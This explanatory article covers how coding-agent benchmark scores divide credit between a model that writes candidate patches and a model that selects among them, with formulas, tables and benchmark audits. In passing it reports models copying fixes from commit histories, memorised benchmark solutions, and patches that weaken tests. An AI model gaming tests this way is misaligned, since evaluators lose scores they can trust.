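# Coding-agent benchmark scores when one model chooses among another model's solutions

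## What a coding-agent score measures

A coding agent is a language model that works on a software project by issuing commands to read files, run programs and edit code, and then submits a result. Researchers compare coding agents on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of programming tasks with automatic grading, and report the percentage of tasks solved. For many of these scores, one model writes several complete solutions to each task, another picks one, and only that one is graded. Reports still tend to list the combined result as a single score under one name.

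In April 2026, Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026), a group at Stanford, UC Berkeley and NVIDIA, announced that their method, LLM-as-a-Verifier, had beaten Claude Opus 4.6, GPT 5.4 and Google's Gemini models on two coding benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2.0. According to a note under the chart, Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash each made three attempts at every SWE-bench Verified task, and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose among the nine. On Terminal-Bench, Opus 4.6 made all five attempts and Gemini 2.5 Flash again chose. So Opus 4.6, one of the models the method beat, also wrote many of the method's winning solutions.

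The full paper, *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026), reports a SWE-bench Verified score of 78.2%. This score measures the combined system, not the coding ability of Gemini 2.5 Flash or Opus 4.6 alone. The larger Gemini 2.5 Pro, working alone, solves 54.4% of the same tasks on the *SWE-bench Verified* leaderboard run by Vals AI, an independent testing company. Opus 4.6 wrote only a third of the solutions available to choose from. Choosing among attempts is a legitimate way to build a better system, and the paper discloses how the score was produced, but readers who see the score without that explanation can't tell what it measures.

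The *generator* is the model that writes solutions, and each complete attempt at a task is a *candidate*. The *selector*, also called a verifier, critic, judge or reward model, is the model or procedure that picks which candidate to submit.

### One task from start to finish

SWE-bench, the benchmark behind most published cases of this kind, draws its tasks from GitHub, where many open-source projects keep their code. Users report a bug there as an "issue", and developers answer with a "pull request", a proposed change to the code. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *SWE-bench*, started from about 90,000 pull requests. They kept the 2,294 that had been merged, resolved an issue, changed the project's tests, and had at least one test that failed before the fix and passed after it. In 2024 OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of these tasks, with three engineers on each, and published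 the 500 that passed as SWE-bench Verified. All 500 come from 12 Python projects, and by the programmer Simon Willison's count, 231 come from the web framework Django.

In Django task 11451, for example, the issue is that Django's login function queries the database even when nobody has supplied a username. The agent gets the text of the issue and a copy of the repository from before the fix, but not the tests.

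The model works on the repository through a *harness*, also called a scaffold, which is the software that gives the model its tools, prompts and limits. The harness sends the issue to the model, and the model responds with a command, such as a search for the login function. The harness runs the command in an isolated container and returns the output, and this repeats until the model submits or reaches a limit. The full record of a run's commands, outputs and edits is a *trajectory*. The run ends with a patch, which is a list of lines to add and remove. Django's developers had fixed issue 11451 with a two-line patch that makes the login function return early if the username or password is missing.

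The grader then applies the agent's patch and runs two sets of tests, as OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes. Tests in the first set fail on the old code and must pass with the patch. Tests in the second set already passed and must still pass, which guards against a fix that breaks something else. If any test in either set fails, the agent fails the whole task. No human reads the patch, and it can look nothing like the developers' own and still get full marks if the tests pass.

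The plainest score from this procedure is *pass@1*: the share of tasks solved by a single attempt, with no choice among attempts, averaged over runs where there are several. On 500 tasks near 78%, the sampling error of a single run is about 1.9 percentage points by ordinary binomial arithmetic. (Two systems that face the same 500 tasks share some of that error, so a direct comparison is somewhat tighter.)

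A selector runs after the agents have finished and before grading starts. It may read the candidates and their trajectories, but in a fair evaluation it never sees the hidden tests. The grader receives one patch per task and doesn't distinguish a model's only attempt from a patch selected from nine candidates, so a selected score can easily be mistaken for a pass@1 score. Some simple formulas show how much of the score to credit to selection, but they require more than the headline number.

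Terminal-Bench works similarly but covers a wider range of tasks, from scientific workflows and network configuration to security holes. Each task has its own container, a human-verified solution and a set of tests, and the agent works through a command line. In one current task, the agent must replace part of a Python graph library with code that gives the same answers at least 5,000 times faster. Version 2.0 had only 89 tasks, so each one noticeably affects the score. Kwok and colleagues report that selection raised the success rate from 81.8% to 86.4%, a gain of about four tasks.

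### Model, harness, system

A coding-agent score measures either a model in a particular harness or a system of several models. It can't measure a model alone, because a model can't open a file without a harness. Testers can come closest by making the harness as simple as possible and using the same one for every model.

The SWE-bench team uses mini-SWE-agent to compare language models. The model gets a description of the problem and a bash shell, the standard Linux command line. It works in a loop, reasoning, issuing a command and reading the output, without special search or editing tools or a second model to review its work. The team built this setup because its main leaderboard had come to include very different systems, from simple agent loops to what it calls "multi-rollout and review type systems", which make several attempts or check their own work. All of these are valid ways to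 fix bugs, but the team had first wanted to compare the language models themselves.

A shell-only score is the closest available measure of the model itself, but it can still depend on the version of the harness. Version 1 of mini-SWE-agent read commands from the model's text and set the sampling temperature (the amount of randomness in its output) to zero where the model allowed it. Version 2 uses the model's built-in tool calling and does not set the temperature, and the team warns that results from the two versions are not necessarily comparable. Independent runs can still agree closely. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 76.8% on SWE-bench's shell-only board, in the figures Willison reproduces, and 76.4% when Vals AI ran it in the same harness. Gemini 3 Flash scored 75.8% and 75.0%, respectively.

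Changing the harness has a larger effect. Vals AI reports that GPT 5.5 scored 82.6% in mini-SWE-agent, 76.4% in OpenAI's Codex and 76.2% in a harness from the company Factory, all on the same tasks. The model scored over six points higher in mini-SWE-agent, a bare shell, than in either commercial product. The gap was smaller for Claude Opus 4.8, which scored 88.6% in mini-SWE-agent and 85.8% in Anthropic's Claude Code.

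Because of these differences, the apparent gain from selection in the opening case depends on the baseline. Two of the three generators, Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, scored 76.8% and 75.8% on the shell-only board, and 78.2% looks like a small but real gain over those scores. But it is the same as Vals AI's figure for the third generator, Opus 4.6 with extended thinking, working alone with one attempt per task. The match is a coincidence, and the settings may well differ, but it shows that a baseline borrowed from another tester's run can erase the apparent gain from using nine candidates and a selector. The only baseline worth much is the average result of the same candidates the selector chose from.

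A system can use several models without having one choose among another's solutions. R&D World (2026) compared Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same weights. When a safety classifier fires during a Fable 5 run, the older Opus 4.8 takes over. Mythos 5 scored 88.0% on Terminal-Bench 2.1 and Fable 5 scored 84.3%, a gap that R&D World attributes to this fallback. Fable 5's score therefore includes some of Opus 4.8's work.

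Even with one model and one harness, the score also depends on reasoning effort, which is how long the developer's settings let the model think. *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Franzen, 2026) reports that on one current benchmark, Fable 5.2 scored worse at its maximum setting, which cost an average of $44.70 a task, than at the setting below. In the launch table for that benchmark, Fable ran at the second-highest setting and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at medium.

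### Faults in the tests and the tasks

All of this assumes that passing the tests means solving the problem. OpenAI, which created SWE-bench Verified, stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026 for two reasons.

The first was bad tests. OpenAI took 138 tasks that its model o3 had failed to solve consistently over 64 runs, and had at least six engineers review each one. They found material faults in 59.4% of the tasks. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details that were not in the issue. For example, the tests for one task from the code checker pylint import a function called `get_annotation`, so an agent fails if it fixes the bug but gives its function another name. In another 18.8%, the tests covered behaviour that was missing from the description.

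The second reason was contamination. The tasks and their fixes are public, and models train on public code. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models about the tasks, and each reproduced fixes or task details from memory. GPT-5.2 recalled the fix to Django 11451, the login task above. The other two models were Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, which were both generators in the opening case.

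OpenAI's audit judged 59% of 138 tasks, or 82, to be extremely difficult or impossible even for the most capable model. By September 2026, Vals AI had Claude Opus 5 at 97.0%, which leaves 15 failures in the entire benchmark. It must therefore have solved at least 67 of the 82 faulty tasks. Perhaps newer models are better at guessing what a project's developers would have wanted, or perhaps they have memorized the solutions, but the score alone isn't enough to tell which.

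OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, a harder set with 731 public tasks in several programming languages. The best pass rate on it rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited that benchmark too, and withdrew its recommendation in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated pipeline with human supervision marked 27.4% of the tasks as broken and a panel of engineers marked 34.1%. OpenAI's overall estimate is about 30%. Some of the faults are the opposite of the one in the pylint example, because the tests check too little and an incomplete fix passes. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro after catching some models copying solutions from the projects' commit histories.

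Faults like these can distort a selector's results as well as a generator's. A selector that picks the sounder of two patches loses the point if that patch fails only because the tests require a function name the task never mentioned. A selector could also score the point without evaluating the patches if it has memorised the official fix.

Fixing a benchmark's tasks also changes scores. When the Terminal-Bench (2026) team fixed 28 of the 89 tasks in version 2.0, Opus 4.6 in Claude Code improved by 12.1%. In the opening case, which used the unrepaired version with Opus 4.6 as the generator, selection raised the score by 4.6 points.

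A patch that passes good tests may still not be useful. In March 2026 the evaluation organisation METR published a study in which four maintainers, the people who decide what goes into a project, reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests from three SWE-bench Verified projects without knowing who or what had written each one. They also reviewed 47 of the original human fixes and accepted 68%, although the projects had merged all of them, so METR scaled the agents' results against that figure. The maintainers' acceptance rate for the agents' work was about 24 percentage points below the automated grader's pass rate after scaling, and about 35 points below it without scaling.

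Maintainers rejected some patches for style, and others because they broke other code or did not fix the bug. METR cautions that this does not show that agents cannot write mergeable code, since the agents, unlike human contributors, had one try and no feedback. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025. Still, the result is evidence against reading a 60% score as "fixes 60% of real bugs". Scores for patches that a selector has picked presumably overstate real fixes too, unless the selector looks for the things maintainers care about.

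### Benchmarks in current use

SWE-bench Verified is no longer useful for comparing leading models. Vals AI has archived it as saturated, and the research group Epoch AI labels it "flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) adopted SWE-Bench Pro for its public dashboard and runs every model in the same harness, as CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* explains, but OpenAI no longer recommends the benchmark.

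Terminal-Bench's maintainers have kept it in use by revising it. Version 4.0, from August 2026, has 66 tasks, with the same eight-hour limit for each. The maintainers now remove tasks once every current model solves them reliably. Each row of the leaderboard names both the model and the harness.

*FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), from Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, targets the gap that METR measured. Open-source maintainers wrote the grading criteria for their projects, and a solution that misses any blocking criterion scores zero. Claude Opus 5.5 led at the October release with 45.5%, and in November Anthropic reported 49.1% for Fable 5.2. Anthropic's launch table also included FrontierSWE v2, where Fable 5.2 scored 69.9%. Cognition uses DeepSWE v1.1 for comparison.

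Kwok and colleagues ran their April experiment on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2.0, so their absolute scores are of little use for judging the models of late 2026. Their comparison between a single attempt and a chosen attempt is more reliable, because both were scored on the same tasks with the same faults.

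## How to divide a score between the model that writes and the model that chooses

Suppose a generator makes four attempts at each of 100 tasks, and a selector picks one attempt per task to submit. All four attempts are correct on 40 tasks, exactly one is correct on 30, and none is correct on the remaining 30. The selector's choice affects the score only on the 30 tasks with one correct attempt, because on every other task the attempts are either all correct or all wrong.

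If the selector finds the correct candidate on 80% of the mixed tasks, the system scores 40 + 24 = 64. If it finds the correct candidate on only 40% of them, the system scores 40 + 12 = 52. The generator wrote the same 400 patches both times, so the selector accounts for the entire 12-point difference. Choosing at random would find the correct candidate a quarter of the time, for a score of 47.5, and a perfect selector would score 70.

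### The measures

For a benchmark of *N* tasks with *k* candidates each, let *c*ᵢ be the number of correct candidates on task *i*. The *random baseline*, *R*, is the expected score from choosing one candidate at random for each task. The *oracle pass@k*, *O*, is the share of tasks with at least one correct candidate.

$$R=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{c_i}{k}\qquad\qquad O=\frac{\text{number of tasks with } c_i\ge 1}{N}$$

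*Best@k*, *B*, is the share of tasks on which the selector's pick is correct, provided the selector has not seen the grading tests. Two measures of the selector follow:

$$\text{selection gain}=B-R\qquad\qquad \text{recovered share}=\frac{B-R}{O-R}$$

In the example they come out like this:

| Who chooses | Score | Selection gain (points) | Recovered share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random draw | 47.5 | 0 | 0% |
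| Selector right on 40% of mixed tasks | 52 | 4.5 | 20% |
| Selector right on 80% of mixed tasks | 64 | 16.5 | 73% |
| Perfect selector | 70 | 22.5 | 100% |

Both measures can be negative. A selector that found the correct candidate on only 10% of the mixed tasks would score 43, less than choosing at random would.

Selection gain is the number of points the selector adds to the score. It depends heavily on the generator, because the selector can add points only on mixed tasks, where some solutions are correct and others are not. A generator that nearly always succeeds or nearly always fails on each task leaves few of these. Recovered share corrects for that. It equals (*a* − *r*)/(1 − *r*), where *a* is how often the selector is right on mixed tasks and *r* is how often a random draw would be.

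Some papers divide Best@k by the oracle score instead, which makes the selector look better. *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* (Mohsin, Kim and colleagues, 2026) calls this ratio selection efficiency and reports 0.72 for its untrained model, Qwen3-Coder-30B, on 270 SWE-bench Verified tasks. The selected patch was correct on 33.5% of tasks, and the oracle score was 46.7%. But a random draw from the same eight candidates scored 26.0%, which already gives a ratio of 0.56. The recovered share was 36%.

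In these data, the size of the gain depends on the baseline. A single attempt by the model with sampling randomness turned off solved 31.9%. Seven of the eight candidates were sampled at a higher temperature and were worse on average, so choosing among the eight at random solved only 26.0%. The selector raised that to 33.5%, a gain of 7.5 points over random choice but only 1.6 points over the single attempt. Most of the selector's gain therefore made up for the loss caused by the extra randomness. The 7.5-point gain is the right figure for judging the selector, and the 1.6-point gain is the right one for deciding whether to build the system.

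### Estimating pass@k

Testers often collect more attempts than the *k* they want to report on. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, the OpenAI paper that introduced the Codex model, gave the standard way to use them all. For a task with *n* attempts, of which *c* are correct:

$$\text{pass@}k=1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The denominator counts the ways to draw *k* attempts from *n*, and the numerator counts the draws that contain no correct attempt. The benchmark score is the average of pass@*k* over tasks. On a task with one correct attempt out of four, three of the six possible pairs miss it, so pass@2 is 50% for that task. Averaged over all tasks in the example, pass@2 is 55%. With *k* = 1 the formula gives 47.5%, the random baseline, and with *k* = 4 it gives the oracle's 70%.

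Chen and colleagues show that computing 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ from the single-attempt success rate *p* gives a biased estimate even within one task. Applied to a benchmark's overall score in the example, the formula gives a figure that is far too high. It predicts that four attempts would cover 92% of tasks, when they cover 70%. This happens because the formula assumes that every task is equally hard, while in practice repeated attempts tend to fail on the same tasks.

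The estimator is unbiased only if *n* is at least *k* and each attempt is an independent draw from the same model. *Pass@K Policy Optimization* (2025) proves that no unbiased estimator exists for smaller *n*, so four attempts can't give an unbiased pass@8. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) points out the second condition, which rules out attempts that start from feedback on earlier ones. It also rules out a pool of patches from three different models, though the pool's oracle score is still easy to count directly.

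### Why the oracle is not a result

Chen and colleagues describe pass@k as the score when "an oracle with prior knowledge of the unit tests" chooses the solution. One version of Codex solved 37.7% of 164 short Python problems with a single sample per problem. With 100 samples per problem, the score rose to 44.5% when they chose the sample with the highest average probability per token under the model, a rule that doesn't need the grading tests. Choosing with the grading tests raised the score to 77.5%. The probability rule therefore recovered about 17% of the available gain.

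A selector that runs the grading tests uses no judgement about code. It gets the same score as a system that submits all *k* patches and gets credit if any of them works. The benchmark's tests came from the people who had already fixed each bug, so a developer with a new bug has no such tests.

*Test-Time Self-Play* (2026) describes a range of rules for selecting among candidate solutions to competitive programming problems. The weakest rule accepts every candidate. A stronger rule runs the problem's public tests, which a human contestant could also run. The strongest rule runs the public and private tests together, and the paper also uses it as the final grader. A system that selects with the strongest rule can therefore fail only when none of its candidates is correct.

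Oracle figures are still useful for measuring the generator, as long as they aren't treated as scores. Mohsin and colleagues ran their model with eight differently worded sets of problem-solving instructions. For 61.0% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, at least one of the eight runs produced a correct solution. They left that figure out of their table of methods because no procedure reaches it without access to the answers. Their best procedure that didn't use the answers solved 52.8%.

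### GPT-5.4 nano choosing among its own patches

*Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (Sunkaraneni, Beneventano and colleagues, 2026) tested how much of the gap a cheap model can recover. GPT-5.4 nano, a small OpenAI model running in mini-SWE-agent, made eight independent attempts at each SWE-bench Verified task. Selection then had two stages.

First, critics filter the patches. A critic reads the issue and one patch, and predicts whether the patch would make the failing test pass without breaking other tests. Five critics vote on each patch, and in the best setting the system discards only the patches that get no yes votes.

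Comparators then judge the surviving patches in pairs. The comparator is prompted to write one sentence on what is probably wrong in the code, list what each patch changes, and check both patches against that hypothesis before naming a winner or declaring a tie. It is also prompted to ignore visible effort and prefer the smallest patch that fixes the issue. Each pair is judged in both orders, in case the comparator favours whichever patch comes first, and a patch must win both times to win the pair. The patch with the most wins goes to the grader.

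GPT-5.4 nano both wrote the candidates and chose among them, which is called *self-selection*. When a different model chooses, it is called *cross-model selection*. The judges never ran code or opened the repository. They saw the first 2,000 characters of the issue and the first 8,000 of each patch.

A single run of GPT-5.4 nano solved 67.0% of the tasks, the selected patches solved 76.4%, and an oracle that always picked a correct patch when one existed would have solved 79.0%. The paper reports that selection recovered 78.3% of the possible gain, or 9.4 of 12.0 points. However, the 67.0% came from a separate run, and the eight candidates averaged 68.4%. Measured from that average, selection gained 8.0 of a possible 10.6 points, or about 75%, which is still very good for a small model reading fragments of text.

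Most of the gain came from the comparisons. Without the critics, the system scored 75.8%, solving three fewer tasks than with them. Simple selection rules did worse. Always choosing the shortest patch scored 69.4%, and choosing the patch most similar to the others scored 70.0%.

The same approach worked less well on other generators. Sunkaraneni and colleagues applied a simpler version, with comparators only and three votes per pair, to eight-candidate pools from four models:

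| Generator | Random baseline | Best@8 | Oracle pass@8 | Selection gain (points) | Recovered share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 68.4% | 75.7% | 79.0% | 7.3 | 69% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 66.4% | 72.3% | 79.2% | 5.9 | 46% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 53.8% | 67.1% | 76.6% | 13.3 | 58% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 56.0% | 61.0% | 74.8% | 5.0 | 27% |

Selection gained the most, 13.3 points, on the Qwen3.6-35B-A3B pool, because that model's inconsistent results left the most to recover. The share recovered was only the second highest. On the Gemma pool, selection scored five points higher than a random draw but slightly lower than submitting the first attempt, which scored 61.8%. Submitting the shortest patch did better than both, at 62.8%.

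Another experiment in the paper shows how much a recovered share depends on its baseline. Giving the comparator access to the repository raised the score from 67.0% to 69.6% on the same Qwen3.6-27B candidates, so the improvement must come from better choosing. The paper reports a recovered share of 24% before and 40% after. Those percentages imply a baseline of about 63%, but the paper's table gives 66.4% for this model's pool, which would make the shares 5% and 25%. The 2.6-point improvement is safer to quote because it doesn't depend on the baseline.

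### Why picking cannot beat the pool

Even a perfect selector can't pick a correct solution from a pool that has none, so best@k can't exceed oracle pass@k on the same pool.

Sunkaraneni and colleagues develop a theory of this that separates *coverage*, whether the pool contains a correct candidate, from *identifiability*, whether the available evidence can distinguish it from the others. More samples improve coverage without necessarily improving identifiability. In their proof, a generator draws evenly from *M* options, all good except one, and nothing in the draws indicates which is bad. Correct candidates are plentiful, but no selector can reliably tell a good option from the bad one, even after a million more samples.

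Where the evidence is better than useless, repetition can strengthen it. Suppose each comparison of a good candidate with a bad one favours the good one with probability at least ½ + *σ*, and each critic rejects a bad candidate with probability at least *β* and never rejects a good one. With *m* critic votes per candidate and *r* comparator votes per pair, the chance that the system ends up with a bad choice is at most

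$$P(\text{no good candidate among the } k)+k^2(1-\beta)^m e^{-2r\sigma^2}$$

More judging shrinks the second term towards zero without changing the first. The first term shrinks with more sampling, but only down to the share of tasks that the generator has no chance of solving. The paper calls these tasks blind spots.

The bound may be too optimistic about weak selectors. On competition mathematics, the measured *σ* was 0.40, and about ten votes would bring the exponential factor down to 5%. For a comparator reading SWE-bench patches without the repository, *σ* was 0.04, and the same reduction would take over 900 votes. The theorem also assumes that the advantage holds for every pair, not just on average, and that repeated votes are independent. Independence is doubtful because a model that misreads a patch once will probably misread it again. On the GPT-5.4 nano pool, one vote per pair scored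 75.5%, three votes 76.2% and fifteen votes 75.9%.

The ceiling argument doesn't depend on those assumptions, and this system came close to its ceiling. Of the 118 tasks that the full system failed, 105 had no correct patch among the eight candidates, so a perfect selector would have rescued only the other 13. Doubling the pool to 16 candidates raised the oracle score from 79.0% to 79.2%, a gain of one task. Some of the 105 may be tasks that the writing model can't solve, and others may have the faulty tests that OpenAI's audit found, in which case a more skilled model wouldn't help.

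### When the selector helps to write

The ceiling applies only to a selector that submits a finished candidate unchanged. *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (2026) defines a verifier as a procedure that scores a candidate patch, and scoring a patch does not change it. In many systems, however, the reviewing model also helps write the solution by fixing a line before submission, giving the generator feedback on what is wrong, or rejecting all the candidates and triggering another attempt.

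In the example, the better selector scored 64. Suppose it also sends comments back on the 30 tasks where no candidate was correct, and the generator then solves 10 of them. The score rises to 74, above the supposed ceiling of 70, and the recovered share becomes 118%. A share above 100% proves that something other than picking took place, but a selector that repairs some patches and misjudges others can still end up below 100%. It's better to check in the logs that all the candidates predate the selector's first call and that the submitted patch matches one of them exactly.

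Mohsin and colleagues make the same point about their own system, where the verifier decides whether the agent revises a patch, looks elsewhere in the code or stops. The system tries up to eight combinations of edit location and repair approach. For each patch, the agent writes a test that should reproduce the bug, and the system runs it with and without the patch. A test that passes both times earns no credit, since it hasn't detected the bug. The resulting score determines which lines of search continue. This procedure solved 264 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks, against 234 for eight ordinary samples, and used less than half as many agent steps. Computing a selection gain from the final patches would make little sense, because the verifier had already influenced which patches the agent wrote.

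Feedback can also fail to help. When the same team asked the agent to audit its own submitted patch up to three times, between 78% and 85% of the audits changed no code. With these audits, the agent solved 36.8% of tasks, slightly below the 37.8% in the paper's single-attempt reference.

To find out whether a reviewer's comments helped, a tester needs a control in which the generator gets the same number of retries without comments. Otherwise, the reviewer gets credit for what a second attempt would have achieved anyway.

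### The crossed experiment

The measures so far describe one selector working on one pool. To divide credit between a weak model and a strong one, a tester has to swap them in each role separately. Each model writes a pool of candidates, and both models then choose from each pool, which gives four scores. Both selectors see the same candidates, so any difference between their scores on a pool comes from how they choose. A fifth score comes from running the strong model alone with the same budget as the mixed system.

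Mohsin and colleagues ran the four-way part with the untrained and trained versions of their model, on the 270 tasks they had kept out of training:

| | Untrained verifier | Trained verifier |
|---|---|---|
| **Untrained generator** | 31.9% | 36.5% |
| **Trained generator** | 38.5% | 43.0% |

Training improved the complete system by 11.1 points. The trained verifier added 4.6 points with the old generator and 4.5 with the trained one. The trained generator added 6.6 points with the old verifier and 6.5 with the trained one. The two contributions therefore add up, and the verifier accounts for roughly 40% of the improvement.

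The *interaction* is the difference between the verifier's contribution with one generator and its contribution with the other. Here it was −0.1 points, with a 95% interval from −2.6 to 2.4. When the interaction is large, no single division of credit is correct, because each model's share depends on which model is swapped first. One convention is to average the two orders, but publishing all four scores is more informative.

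This experiment is a limited template because both models are versions of one 30-billion-parameter model, and the interval is wide enough to include an interaction half as large as the verifier's effect. The corner scores of 31.9% and 43.0% are the paper's single-attempt results, not its best-of-eight results, so the experiment doesn't cleanly isolate the effect of a selector that picks from a finished pool.

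Interactions are probably larger between models that differ more. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used 15 models as both generators and verifiers on mathematics, knowledge and reasoning questions. Weak generators' errors were easier to detect. When GPT-4o filtered the answers, the performance gap between the 9-billion- and 27-billion-parameter Gemma models shrank by 75.7%. With strong generators, or on very easy or very hard questions, GPT-4o was hardly more useful as a verifier than a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. These weren't coding tasks, and the study measured the average quality of the answers that survived the filter, not the quality of one final pick. But if coding shows the same pattern, a selector's gain on a weak generator's patches is a poor predictor of its gain on a strong generator's patches.

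The strong-model-alone arm matters because the other four arms can all show good results even when the system wastes money. In the example, if the selector that scored 64 is a strong model and the one that scored 52 is the generator itself, the strong model is clearly the better chooser. But if the strong model would solve 66 tasks by itself on the same budget, there's no reason to have the weak model write anything. If it would solve only 55, the combination solves nine more tasks for the same money. The budget has to include every discarded candidate and every call to the selector, and the strong model should be free to spend it on longer reasoning or on several attempts of its own.

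Published comparisons rarely include this arm, and the closest ones are discouraging. In the GPT-5.4 nano experiment, the eight attempts cost about $0.90 per task, or $0.11 each, and full selection raised the total to roughly $1.25. Sunkaraneni and colleagues cite an external result for Claude Opus 4.5 of 76.4% at $1.05, which matches the experiment's score for slightly less money. They note that the comparison isn't controlled, since provider settings, caching and budgets differ.

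*SWE-VERIFIER* (2026) reports results and costs for the trajectory-selection method of Kwok and colleagues, run on other generators. Selecting among three attempts by MiniMax-M2.7 scored 75.9%, compared with 75.5% for a single attempt, at 3.5 times the cost. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, selection scored 74.3%, compared with 72.6%, at 4.2 times the cost. An oracle that always chose a correct MiniMax attempt when one existed would have scored 82.2%, so the selector achieved about 6% of the possible gain over a single attempt.

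### Mixed pools and their best member

A *mixed pool* contains candidates from two or more models, and its random baseline is misleading. Suppose one model solves 80% of tasks and another solves 50%, and each contributes one patch. A random draw scores 65%. A selector that always takes the first model's patch, without reading either, scores 80% and has a selection gain of 15 points. This gain comes entirely from favoring the better model, which a leaderboard would identify, and doesn't show that the selector can judge a patch.

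The fair baseline is the best single model in the pool. Kwok and colleagues describe a pool of one attempt each by Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and MiniMax M2.5. The three models averaged 76.1%, and selecting among their solutions scored 78.2%. That is 2.1 points above the average but 1.4 points, or seven tasks out of 500, above Opus 4.5, the best of the three.

Even this comparison gives the mixed system more attempts than its rival. A stricter one would give the best member the same number of attempts and apply the same selector to them, which would show whether mixing models helped or whether extra candidates from one model would have helped as much. The comparison also has a small bias in the single model's favor, because the model with the highest score in one run probably had some luck in that run. Testers should therefore use earlier results to pick the best member if possible.

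### How much of a difference is noise

A benchmark is a sample of tasks, and another sample would have given another score. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, sets out the standard calculation. For a score *p* on *n* tasks that each pass or fail, the standard error is

$$SE=\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}=\sqrt{\frac{0.78\times 0.22}{500}}\approx 0.0185$$

A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or 3.6 percentage points, each way, so a score of 78% on SWE-bench Verified is compatible with a true rate of about 74% to 82% on tasks of the same kind. The formula treats the tasks as independent. Miller found that on a reading-comprehension benchmark with many questions about the same passages, the proper standard error was about three times the one calculated by assuming independence. SWE-bench Verified draws nearly half its tasks from Django, so a margin of 3.6 points is probably too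 narrow for claims about software projects in general.

Scores also vary between identical runs. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran three models in two harnesses on SWE-bench Verified, ten times per configuration. The gap between the best and worst of ten identical runs ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 points, and setting the temperature to zero didn't remove it. Variation of this size could easily explain the 1.4-point difference between GPT-5.4 nano's separate run and the average of its eight candidates. The average is the better estimate of pass@1 because it pools eight runs.

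When two systems face the same tasks, Miller recommends taking the difference in their scores on each task and computing the standard error of those differences. This greatly reduces the standard error when comparing a selector with its own random baseline, because the difference is zero on every task where the candidates are all correct or all wrong. In the 100-task example, the better selector's gain of 16.5 points has a margin of about 6.6 points with this method. Treating 64 and 47.5 as unrelated scores would give a margin of 12.8 points, which the gain would only just exceed.

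When two systems each submit one patch per task, the lead of one over the other depends only on the tasks that one solves and the other doesn't. If there are *D* such tasks, the standard error of the lead is roughly √*D* tasks. A lead of seven tasks, like the one over Opus 4.5, passes the 95% threshold only if *D* is 12 or less. That seems unlikely here, since the oracle score of 84.4% means that the other two models between them solved at least 38 tasks that Opus 4.5 missed.

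Repeating the whole experiment makes it easier to distinguish small gains from noise. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) reports that, in paired comparisons on a set of 500 mathematics problems, the randomness of the models' answers usually contributed more than twice as much error as the choice of problems. More runs reduce that part of the error without any new tasks, but many may be needed. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) cites a power analysis on SWE-bench Verified in which detecting a two-point improvement in pass@1 takes about nine runs, and a one-point improvement about 36.

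## A stronger model choosing among a weaker model's solutions

Cross-model selection is easiest to interpret when a weak model writes every candidate and strong models do all the choosing. A team at Scale AI, which makes training data and tests for AI models, reported such an experiment in *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (January 2026). Two small open-weight models from Alibaba's Qwen family wrote the patches. On an average attempt, Qwen3-32B solved 22.6% of SWE-bench Verified, and Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B, which is specialized for programming, solved 39.6%. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 chose among 16 attempts, the scores rose to 40.6% for Qwen3-32B and 54.2% for Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B.

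### How the rubric system works

The generator first makes 16 independent attempts at each of the 500 tasks. It works in the SWE-agent harness, with a limit of 30 turns per attempt for Qwen3-32B and 50 for Qwen3-Coder.

Sonnet 4.5 then receives the issue and a copy of the repository from before the fix. It has up to 30 turns to search and read the code, including the project's existing tests, but it cannot see the hidden tests, the official fix or the project's history. It writes a *rubric*, a checklist of conditions that a good patch should meet, rather than a patch of its own. Sonnet's rubrics average more than 20 items, each weighted from 1 (nice to have) to 3 (essential). The items cover where the change belongs, how small it should be, the requirements in the issue, the program's behaviour when it runs, and shortcuts such as weakening the tests.

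GPT-5, at its low reasoning setting, marks each patch against the rubric. It gives item *i* a mark *s*ᵢ of 1 or 0, and the patch's score is the weighted share of items that it meets:

$$S=\frac{\sum_i w_i s_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

GPT-5 scores each finished patch using the issue and the rubric. It does not receive the trajectory, because earlier work found that an agent's own account of its reasoning can sway a judge. The system submits the patch with the highest score. Neither strong model has access to the grading tests, so the result is a fair Best@16.

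The team ran four other selectors on the same patches. The recovered shares below follow from the paper's scores.

| How the system chooses | Qwen3-32B | Recovered share | Qwen3-Coder | Recovered share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random draw | 22.6% | 0% | 39.6% | 0% |
| Patch most similar to the other 15 | 33.2% | 37% | 47.6% | 31% |
| Tests written by Sonnet | 33.6% | 38% | 49.0% | 36% |
| Similarity to Sonnet's own patch | 35.0% | 43% | 49.6% | 38% |
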